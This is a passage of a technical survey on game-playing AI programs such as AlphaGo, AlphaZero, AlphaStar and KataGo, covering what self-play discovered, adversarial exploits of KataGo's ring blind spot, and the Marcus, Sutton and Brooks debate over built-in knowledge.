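|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | the real game, for training matches only | for training matches only | a fast simulator, for training and search | a fast driving simulator, for training only |
| Input features | about 16,000 values describing units, items and map | 82 planes: pieces, what each could still be, last 40 moves | 487 planes, including threats, protection and causes of loss | the car's own state, nearby road users, nearby road segments |
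| Network structure | LSTM, 159 million weights | convolutional, with separate outputs for setup and play | separate transformers for setup, moves and beliefs | small network, 650,000 weights |
| Search procedure | none | none; a filter removes unlikely moves | sampled arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead | none |
| Human game records | only how often people buy each item | none | none | 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving |
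| Rewards and training opponents | detailed hand-made rewards; itself and older versions; scripts for purchases | win or loss, with a penalty tied to its own earlier policy; itself | win, draw or loss, with a penalty tied to random play; itself | destination, collision and road edge, with a penalty tied to human driving; itself |

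## What the programs found that human players had not

Programs trained from scratch are known for unfamiliar play, perhaps because they learned without human games. Testing this explanation requires distinguishing rediscovery, novelty and strength. A program rediscovers an idea when it finds, unaided, something players already knew. A move is novel if players did not use it or thought it bad. Novel moves may be worthless, since even a program that moves at random often plays them. Strength is how often the program wins, regardless of who first thought of its moves.

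None of the experiments below measures how human data alone affects novelty. The programs they compare also differ in their networks, hardware and training time. Measuring the effect would require programs that differ only in their use of human data, which the AlphaGo Zero paper does not compare. It would also require counting the strong moves each program plays that are absent from human records.

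### Move 37

AlphaGo, which had learned from people, played the best-known novel move in Go as the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 of the second game at 1 in 10,000. Someone choosing at random among the 325 or so empty points would have played it about 30 times as often. Google did not explain the figure, but it presumably came from the supervised policy, which had learned from mostly amateur games on KGS. The figure is therefore a better estimate of what strong amateurs would do than of what Lee's rivals would do. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game.

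If the figure did come from that policy, AlphaGo's search began with a move prior of 0.0001 for the move it finally played. The selection rule from the first section shows how this can happen. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the match. Let c be 5, and let averages run from −1 to +1, with 0 for a move the search has not tried. A familiar move has a prior of 0.1 and an average that stays at 0.05. An unusual move has a prior of 0.0001. Ignore all other moves. After N simulations, all spent on the familiar move, the scores are

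familiar move: 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 × √N / (1 + N)

unusual move: 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × √N

| Simulations so far | Familiar move | Unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 12,000 | 0.0546 | 0.0548 |

The search first tries the unusual move after about 12,000 simulations. With a prior of 0.1, it would try the move on its second simulation.

If the first evaluation of the unusual move is 0.3, its score rises to about 0.33 and the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so the unusual move needs roughly another 12,000 simulations to overtake the other move. If the first evaluation is 0, the search does not try the unusual move again until about 44,000 simulations have passed.

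A prior learned from people makes the search take longer to try a move but doesn't rule the move out, so whether the search reaches it depends on the thinking time. At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training searches, the 12,000 simulations needed to reach the move take three seconds, a small part of a match with two hours per player. But a search that stopped at 1,600 simulations, as the training searches did, would never have tried it.

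Move 37 shows that learning from human games did not prevent AlphaGo from making a striking discovery, but that training may still have kept it from finding other good moves. Nobody can count the good moves that the search never reached, because they do not appear in the match record. AlphaGo also preferred move 37 partly because of its value network, which had learned from self-play rather than from the human records.

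Lee thought AlphaGo was a calculating machine until he saw the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying afterward, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis now sets a higher standard for true invention, which is to create a game as deep and elegant as Go.

### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

AlphaGo Zero had no prior knowledge from human games to overcome, and its training history shows the order in which it reached ideas that people already had. Silver and colleagues tracked its joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, over the three-day training run.

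| Hours of training | What AlphaGo Zero played |
|---|---|
| 0 | random moves |
| 3 | greedy captures, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | a weak corner move, more often than any other corner sequence |
| 19 | games that show the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 47 | the 3-3 invasion, more often than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | balanced games with several battles at once |

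After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a 3-3 invasion sequence, in which a player moves into the opponent's corner on the point three lines from each edge. Professionals commonly play this sequence, but the program later dropped it for a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. At ten hours, the program had favoured a weak move that was probably also unusual among professionals, so a new move still has to be checked for quality.

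Silver and colleagues also give the times at which AlphaGo Zero discovered five professional joseki, including the small avalanche. Each time is when the sequence first appeared in any self-play game. A short sequence can appear without the program favouring it, because the run produced millions of games with four corners each. The sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often are better evidence of what it had learned. They show that it rediscovered known joseki and later came to prefer new variations, though this preference doesn't prove that a new variation is better than the old one. Testing that would take games between equal programs, each restricted to one of the two sequences.

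Prediction of human moves gives weaker evidence of discovery. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professional moves less accurately than a network of the same design trained on human games, but played better. Silver and colleagues infer that it may have learned a different kind of strategy from human players. But a larger and stronger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3% of the professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the three-day network, so disagreement with human players does not always increase with strength. Some disagreements must also be choices between equally good moves, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish these from discoveries.

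The early 3-3 move allows a rough check on the role of human games. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, used it in the first game of his match against AlphaGo in May 2017. During the game the professional Xu Ying remarked that a childhood teacher "would never allow you to play a '3-3 point' so early", according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). Ke admitted that he was imitating AlphaGo to see how it would handle its own strategy. DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo Zero until October, so every version Ke could have studied had started from human games.

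A program that began by learning from human games had already led professionals to question a rule they learned as children, and AlphaGo Zero later favoured a 3-3 move as well. This is only one example, and the two programs may not have played the move in the same situations. Still, it is some evidence that self-play can lead a program away from human habits whether or not it starts with them.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

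AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looks inside its network to test whether it had come to represent the concepts that people use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, assessed AlphaZero's opening play.

The researchers' main tool was the linear probe. When a network examines a position, its inner layers produce thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts a human concept, such as mobility or the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). Many of the concepts came from existing chess engines, whose programmers had written them into evaluation functions. If a probe predicts a concept better from an inner layer than from the raw input,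 the network has computed something relevant to that concept.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for many concepts, at every block of the network and at many stages of training. They could predict many of the concepts well, and a large share of these emerged at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed abruptly. They also tried to predict the network's value from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the value depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

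McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's choice of openings over training with top players' choices over the years and found notable differences. A second training run developed in nearly the same way as the first, so how play develops probably depends on the learning method as well as on the game.

This is good evidence of rediscovery, but it has limits. A probe shows a correlation, and the network may not use the information when it picks a move. Most of the probes also tested for concepts that people had already defined, so they could not reveal new ones. The predictions were incomplete, so the network may have knowledge that no human concept captures.

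### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They describe several ways in which AlphaZero plays differently from humans. It pushes pawns at the edges of the board, puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces, and switches readily between the two sides of the board. It also accepts slow wins, because its training never rewarded quick ones.

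To find new concepts, they worked in four steps.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions should involve ideas that the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. A concept is a set of weights on the activations whose weighted sum is at least as high all along the preferred line as along the rejected ones. (Where the point of a plan is to avoid something, the comparison is reversed.) They looked for the set with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero.
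3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It trained on some examples of the concept and then faced others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested novelty with 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. From each set they extracted basic patterns of activation and measured how well those patterns could rebuild the concept.

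The novelty score in the last step is the error with human patterns minus the error with AlphaZero's patterns. If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, for example, the score would be 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Because the score only compares the two errors, a concept can pass even if human games contain most of it.

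In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games in 7,857, although the raw inputs varied almost equally. Schut and colleagues treat this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain more concepts. The number of directions is only a rough proxy, because a direction in a network is not the same as a chess concept.

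In the human test, four grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) first solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

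| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, the fourth by only one puzzle, but Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles might also have got better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The new puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

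In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, then withdrew it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, so in one critical line White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and simply continue to develop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

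Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea, but they consider the long-term queen sacrifice behind it new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards. With another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed one afterwards.

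Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's ideas differ from those of human players because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. That would be a direct effect of training without human games. But they also point to differences in goals and computing power. People choose moves that are hard for a tired opponent to answer, or that simplify a winning position, while AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and can calculate through complicated positions. A program that started from human games and then trained by self-play for as long might have developed the same style, but nobody tested one.

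### AlphaStar's armies

AlphaStar's discoveries are harder to judge because Vinyals and colleagues compared its strategies mostly with those of other agents in the league. They counted how many of each unit the Protoss agents built over the 44 days of training. The main agents' mix of units changed over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpreted as strategic progress. The exploiters' mix changed much faster.

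Vinyals and colleagues describe the strategies the exploiters found as specialist ones that may be easy to beat, but they name no particular strategy that an exploiter invented. To test whether the main agents were becoming robust, they also trained 17 opponents to follow strategies picked by hand from human play, such as early flying units, and kept these opponents out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on.

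Newer agents also displaced older ones. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of league players was hardest to exploit. Player 40, created on day 20, entered that mixture immediately and dropped out five days later, completely dominated by newer agents. The strategies therefore kept improving as measured within the league, but human players may already have known all of them.

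Learning from human games probably narrowed AlphaStar's search by steering it away from inhuman abilities that its interface still allowed, such as very precise aim outside its camera view. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent does not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior", but they rely on TLO's judgement and report no experiment testing whether it would use them without the prior.

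The explanation is plausible because AlphaStar, unlike AlphaGo, has no search that could override its human prior. A useful but inhuman way of playing had to win often enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Yet DeepMind's ablation suggests that in StarCraft II the human games helped AlphaStar find far more strategies than they kept it from finding.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

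If the programs found good ideas that people had missed, human play should have improved once players could study them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this on 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

KataGo evaluated each human move by choosing its own move in the same position and estimating the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the quality is 97.

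The quality of human play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the move at which each game's sequence first differed from every earlier game in the database. Over the decades this move tended to come later, because the number of known sequences kept growing. After 2016 and 2017 it suddenly came earlier, meaning that players were leaving known sequences sooner.

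Their regression combines the two measures. The figures below show the difference in winning chance, in percentage points, compared with ordinary moves played before superhuman programs arrived, adjusted for differences between players and between move numbers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| The first novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

The small gain on ordinary moves applies to every move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, they come to about 18 points of winning chance per game against an opponent who had not improved. Novel moves improved even more, by 1.11 points. Before AlphaGo, they were on average 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

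Players could have made much of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help.

- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice. These also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line.
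- Adding 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the database, dated just before the change, barely affected the rise in novelty.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though players may still have copied general habits, such as the early 3-3 move. Shin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the improvement. They compare the periods before and after a single event, with no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs.

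An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that Go players adapted to AI. It argues for judging play with a superhuman program, since a program at human level could not detect the improvement. It also mentions reports of players cheating with AI programs, particularly in online matches during the pandemic. Cheating could have raised the scores for 2020 and 2021, but it is unlikely to explain a rise that began several years earlier.

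The timing also makes it impossible to single out one kind of program for credit. Professionals saw the games of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which first trained on records of human games, in 2016 and early 2017, and those of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

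## What self-play failed to find

Self-play led AlphaGo Zero to new corner sequences, but it also left gaps in what the program learned. A program trained this way learns only from the positions its own play reaches. If it makes a mistake that its copies never punish, nothing in its training corrects the mistake.

Suppose a network wrongly treats a large Black group as safe. It gives Black a value of 0.9 and White's first attacking move a prior of 0.001. When the program plays both sides, White plays elsewhere, Black never has to defend the group, and Black usually wins. Training then moves the value closer to 1, so the error grows. AlphaZero's random noise will sometimes make the search try the attack, but it applies only to the first move of each search. If the later moves also have tiny priors, the search will probably reject the attack.

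Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up for AlphaZero programs in four board games. The frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the 10,000th most common position appeared about 1/10,000 as often as the first. For Connect Four, they compared the networks' values with those of a solver, a program that computes the correct result of any position. The networks' errors grew as positions became rarer, although the rarer positions were easier for the solver.

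Human games have the same problem. The popularity of openings in human chess and Go follows a similar law, and so does the frequency of positions in random play, because the game branches at every move. Human records would add some positions that are underrepresented in self-play, but they would also contain few examples of the rarest ones.

Larger networks do not reliably solve the problem either. They made smaller errors in Connect Four, but in Oware and checkers the programs became weaker beyond a certain network size. Neumann and Gros found that a few late positions recur unusually often in those games, and that the larger networks learned them at the expense of more important early positions.

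Another remedy is to vary the starting positions. According to Tsai and colleagues, KataGo starts some of its training games after several random moves, or from altered versions of positions in earlier games. KataGo still had a serious blind spot, described below.

### Ladders

The ladder, the zigzag chase that AlphaGo received as an input feature, is one of the first tactics Go beginners learn. Each time the defender extends the chased group to two liberties, the attacker takes one away. Each player has only one sensible move, and the same shape recurs further along the diagonal, often for dozens of moves. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge of the board, but if the chase runs into one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker's position is usually disastrous.

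AlphaGo Zero discovered many other basic ideas first and understood ladders only "much later in training", which Silver and colleagues call surprising.

Tian and colleagues attributed ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders to the short reach of convolutional detectors. One stone on the far side of the board can reverse a ladder's result, even if the position around the chased group looks identical. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had enough layers to carry information across the whole board, but it also had to learn which distant points matter for each ladder.

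Search can misread a ladder even though the line hardly branches. Each simulation adds only one position to the tree, so reading a 40-move ladder takes at least 40 simulations down the same line, and a wrong evaluation halfway can send the search elsewhere. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that programs misread ladders even with thousands of simulations per move.

The same paper credits the hand-made ladder inputs that Wu gave KataGo with solving this problem. He addressed other known weaknesses similarly, with liberty inputs that reduce errors about very large groups and extra training positions that cover some complicated openings.

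The evidence on human games is less direct. AlphaGo learned from them but also received ladder inputs, so it is unclear whether the games alone would have been enough. In AlphaGo's ablation, a network trained on the same games without the tactical inputs lost most of its matches against the full version. Human games therefore did not replace the hand-made features, but the ablation removed several at once, so the ladder inputs' share of the effect is unknown.

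### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo's designer did not know to guard against its other weakness. To find it, the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that used more and more search. KataGo did not learn during these games, as it would have in self-play, so the adversary could learn to exploit its mistakes.

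The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to connect a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the ring.

The second adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule:

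| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

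People can use the same trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, a handicap that would let a professional beat any opponent.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players did much better by adapting the attack, beating Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

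Wu suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network and nothing marks when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The researchers found a few internal channels that responded strongly to the ring, but this does not prove that the network counts liberties in this way.

### Attempts at repair

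From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games at positions involving such rings, which he had selected and varied by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this repair again, along with two others. For the first new repair, they trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer and trained it by self-play. They estimate that this program plays at the level of top humans with enough search. The table gives the best result they report against each defence at 65,536 simulations per move.

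| Defence | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolution | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but failed against variations that look almost the same to a person. The transformer result shows that the weakness can appear without convolution, though convolution may still contribute.

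Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions, though they say the cause may lie in deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did to deal with its cycles, or using DeepNash's method, but did not test either.

Hand-made features did not prevent this weakness. KataGo's input planes count liberties only up to three, so the network gets no count for a ring with more, and by the time the ring is down to three it may be too late to save the group. A higher count might help, but neither paper tests one. KataGo also has a plane marking moves forbidden by the rule against repeating a position, yet an attacker that exploited this rule won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations.

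Human games would probably not have been enough either, since such rings are rare in normal play. People understand them after a short explanation because they can apply the general idea of counting liberties to a new shape. The known cases don't settle whether human games would have been enough, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all follow AlphaZero's training method, and FineArt's training is not public.

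The closest evidence comes from a 2024 network that combined convolution with a transformer, which another team trained by supervised learning. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues say the training games for this and a similar project came from both programs and people. That suggests human records don't fully protect a network, but their effect can't be separated from that of the program games.

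### Connect Four and Chomp against a perfect player

In Go nobody can compute the best move, so a mistake becomes visible only when an opponent exploits it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two games in which a solver can check every move. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

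The winning rule in Chomp is to leave the opponent a lost position every time. A board of two rows and two columns shows how to find one:

| Squares left | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned square only | loses | must take it |
| Poisoned square and one neighbour | wins | takes the neighbour |
| Poisoned square and both neighbours | loses | either neighbour taken leaves the other for the opponent |
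| All four | wins | takes the bottom-right square, leaving the position in the row above |

On larger square boards the same idea gives a simple strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After each of the opponent's moves, the first player removes the same number of squares from the other line. Nobody knows an equally simple rule for rectangular boards in general, so the solver has to work through the positions.

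Kong and colleagues trained two programs on each game, an ordinary AlphaZero and a version with an extra training target from the solver. The target gives almost all the probability to the best moves. If there are seven legal moves and one is best, that move gets 99.4% and each of the others gets 0.1%. The solver played no part in the search. For Chomp, they also tried a version that was given the last three positions instead of one.

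They then had each version play 60 games against itself and compared its moves with the solver's. They also tested it on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. The Chomp comparison leaves out positions that are already lost, where no move is better than another.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves in full games, ordinary AlphaZero | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
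| with the last three positions | not tested | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| with solver's moves in training | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Best moves from random positions, ordinary AlphaZero | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| with the last three positions | not tested | 17.6% | 28.6% |
| with solver's moves in training | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

Ordinary AlphaZero never played a perfect game on these boards, and in rectangular Chomp its first move was always wrong. On square boards, it followed the mirror strategy perfectly in the two games that Kong and colleagues print. With the solver's help, the program played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10 × 11 Chomp board, in 34 of 60 on the 9 × 10 board, and in none of the Connect Four games.

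In the ordinary program's Connect Four games, copies of the program also failed to punish mistakes. The solver rated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%). Training on these results would teach the network that such positions are good. The solver's moves did not fix this, and the share rose slightly to 17.4%.

These figures measure agreement with a solver, not wins against other players, and 47% agreement is hardly strong play, although Kong and colleagues call the ordinary programs strong. The programs also trained on far fewer games than DeepMind's did, with 7,000 for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. Neumann and Gros report that their largest Connect Four networks came close to perfect play without a solver's help, so larger networks or more training would probably close some of the gap.

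This experiment used no human games or hand-made tactical features. The solver's moves served the same purpose as expert records in supervised learning, but contained no errors. Human records could help in the same way only where people play better than the program, which is unlikely on rectangular Chomp boards because people have no general rule to follow there. A source of perfect moves is also rarely available, and even the Chomp solver becomes too slow as the board grows.

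## The dispute over built-in knowledge, tested against the results

In 2018 and 2019, three researchers drew different lessons from DeepMind's board-game programs. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw them as evidence that AI systems need built-in structure. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought they showed that supplying human knowledge fails in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that designers had only moved their knowledge to other parts of the system. All three wrote before MuZero and before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, so those results are a fair test of their expectations.

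### Marcus's four variables

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Everything else would come from e.

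Marcus uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. He wrote about a year before DeepMind announced the StarCraft II program of that name, so his remarks about "AlphaStar" concern only the board-game programs.

Marcus finds a good deal of built-in structure in the programs. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search, chose convolutional layers, and supplied the rules and the shape of the board. They used Go's symmetry in training but left it out for chess, a choice that required knowledge of both games. He concludes that the programs illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

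His equation has no separate term for human game records, which would presumably count as experience. If so, AlphaGo Zero's most famous change, the switch from human games to self-play, replaced one kind of experience with another and kept the search, the rules and the convolution. Silver and colleagues counted only the knowledge a programmer would have to replace to make the system learn a different game. Both counts are accurate, and much of the dispute over the phrase "tabula rasa" comes from the difference between them.

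Every program has some built-in knowledge by Marcus's count. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing one is already an assumption. Finding built-in parts in AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't show how much they contributed. Marcus acknowledges this. He ranks his negative claim, that DeepMind removed less knowledge than it claimed, above his positive one, that the right built-in knowledge makes systems better, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds that help.

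In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate knowledge, including representations of objects, sets and locations, as well as causality and translational invariance (the assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it appears). LeCun replied that none of them needed to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's best-known work, on convolutional networks, builds in translational invariance.

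### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a method that uses far more computation. He attributes this pattern to the steadily falling cost of computing. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of any amount of computation, and concludes that designers should build in only methods that can discover things, not the discoveries themselves.

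Even Sutton allows some structure. He writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, and Marcus counts these as built in.

Six days later Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, objected that people still did the intellectual work, but now by designing a network for each problem, choosing how to train it, and assembling and labelling the data. He called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work. He also wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity, specialised chips and computing budgets that only very large companies can afford.

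### Marcus's doubts and the later programs

Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match its Go results with a comparable amount of training but without convolution or something that served a similar purpose. Leela's programmers have since replaced convolution with a transformer and gained about 110 Elo points at the same network size. But that result is for chess, which convolution suits poorly, and a transformer does part of what convolution does, since it applies the same weights to every square. In Go, the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained by self-play reached the level of top humans with enough search. KataGo's convolutional networks are stronger, though they may also have trained for longer. Strong play therefore doesn't require convolution, but Marcus's exact claim, about Go with comparable training, remains untested.

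Brooks made a bolder version of this claim, that a vision system without convolution would need many orders of magnitude more computation. The closest figure from games is much smaller. In Monroe and colleagues' tests on small chess networks, those with the built-in attention bias matched the plain transformer using 62% of the computation. Because the task and the built-in geometry are both different, this is only weak evidence that Brooks's estimate was too high.

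Marcus's second doubt concerned an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from screen images and the score. It was not given the rules or an encoding designed for a particular game, and it did not use symmetry or tree search. He suspected, without giving evidence, that DeepMind had tried it on Go and had not reported that it failed. He also expected that a single system for Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either system had on its own.

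Marcus was partly right about MuZero, which plays both Go and Atari games. Its search doesn't use the rules of the game, but DeepMind kept the tree search, which the earlier Atari system never had, and added a learned model of the game. In Marcus's terms, MuZero has fewer built-in representations (r) but more built-in algorithms (a).

A direct test of whether search must be built in would be a program that learned Go from random play without search, and none of DeepMind's published Go programs did that. AlphaGo's self-play policy comes closest, since it trained and beat Pachi without search, but it had started from human moves. The Othello program that Wu, Guei and colleagues trained with two simulations per move suggests that very little search may be enough, but it played on a small board and still used a search that people had designed.

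Marcus was most clearly right about hidden information. He doubted that AlphaZero's mechanisms would suffice for games in which players cannot see everything, and none of the later programs for such games used its method unchanged. AlphaStar dropped search and returned to learning from human games. OpenAI Five used detailed rewards and scripts. DeepNash needed a new learning rule for Stratego, and Ataraxos needed a network that predicts hidden pieces.

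Most of this new machinery is not the kind Marcus wanted, though. A league of opponents or a penalty tied to an earlier policy is a general tool for learning against opponents and contains nothing about objects or causes. The input to the video-game programs fits his view better. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both received lists of units with their properties, so they did not have to identify objects from an image. AlphaStar's scatter connections, which tie each unit to its place on the map, also made its imitation agent clearly stronger, which is evidence for building in a link between objects and locations, at least for an agent trained by imitation.

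### How Sutton and Brooks fare

Sutton's claim is easiest to test as a prediction that supplied knowledge loses value as computation grows. The best evidence for it is Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, which lost nearly all its value within three years after the engine added a neural network.

Sutton's two game examples support his argument less clearly than he suggests. He presents Deep Blue as a victory of massive search over human understanding of chess, but its designers had also built terms from chess books into its evaluation function. He writes that efforts to use human knowledge in Go proved irrelevant or worse once search worked at scale. But AlphaGo, the program that made the breakthrough, used human games and hand-made features, and it played worse without the features or the rollouts.

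The claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back is the least supported step in his argument. AlphaGo Master kept all of AlphaGo's human knowledge and still became far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and its loss to AlphaGo Zero has several possible causes.

KataGo's extra Go-specific training targets were still reducing the computation it needed when Wu's two-day runs ended, and Stockfish's programmers were still adding new chess inputs in 2026. Sutton could answer that these programs have not had enough computation yet, but he doesn't specify how much it would take for the knowledge to stop helping, so he could give the same answer after any amount. He has a better answer for Stockfish, because his argument depends on computation growing, and the clock limits how much Stockfish can use on each position during a game.

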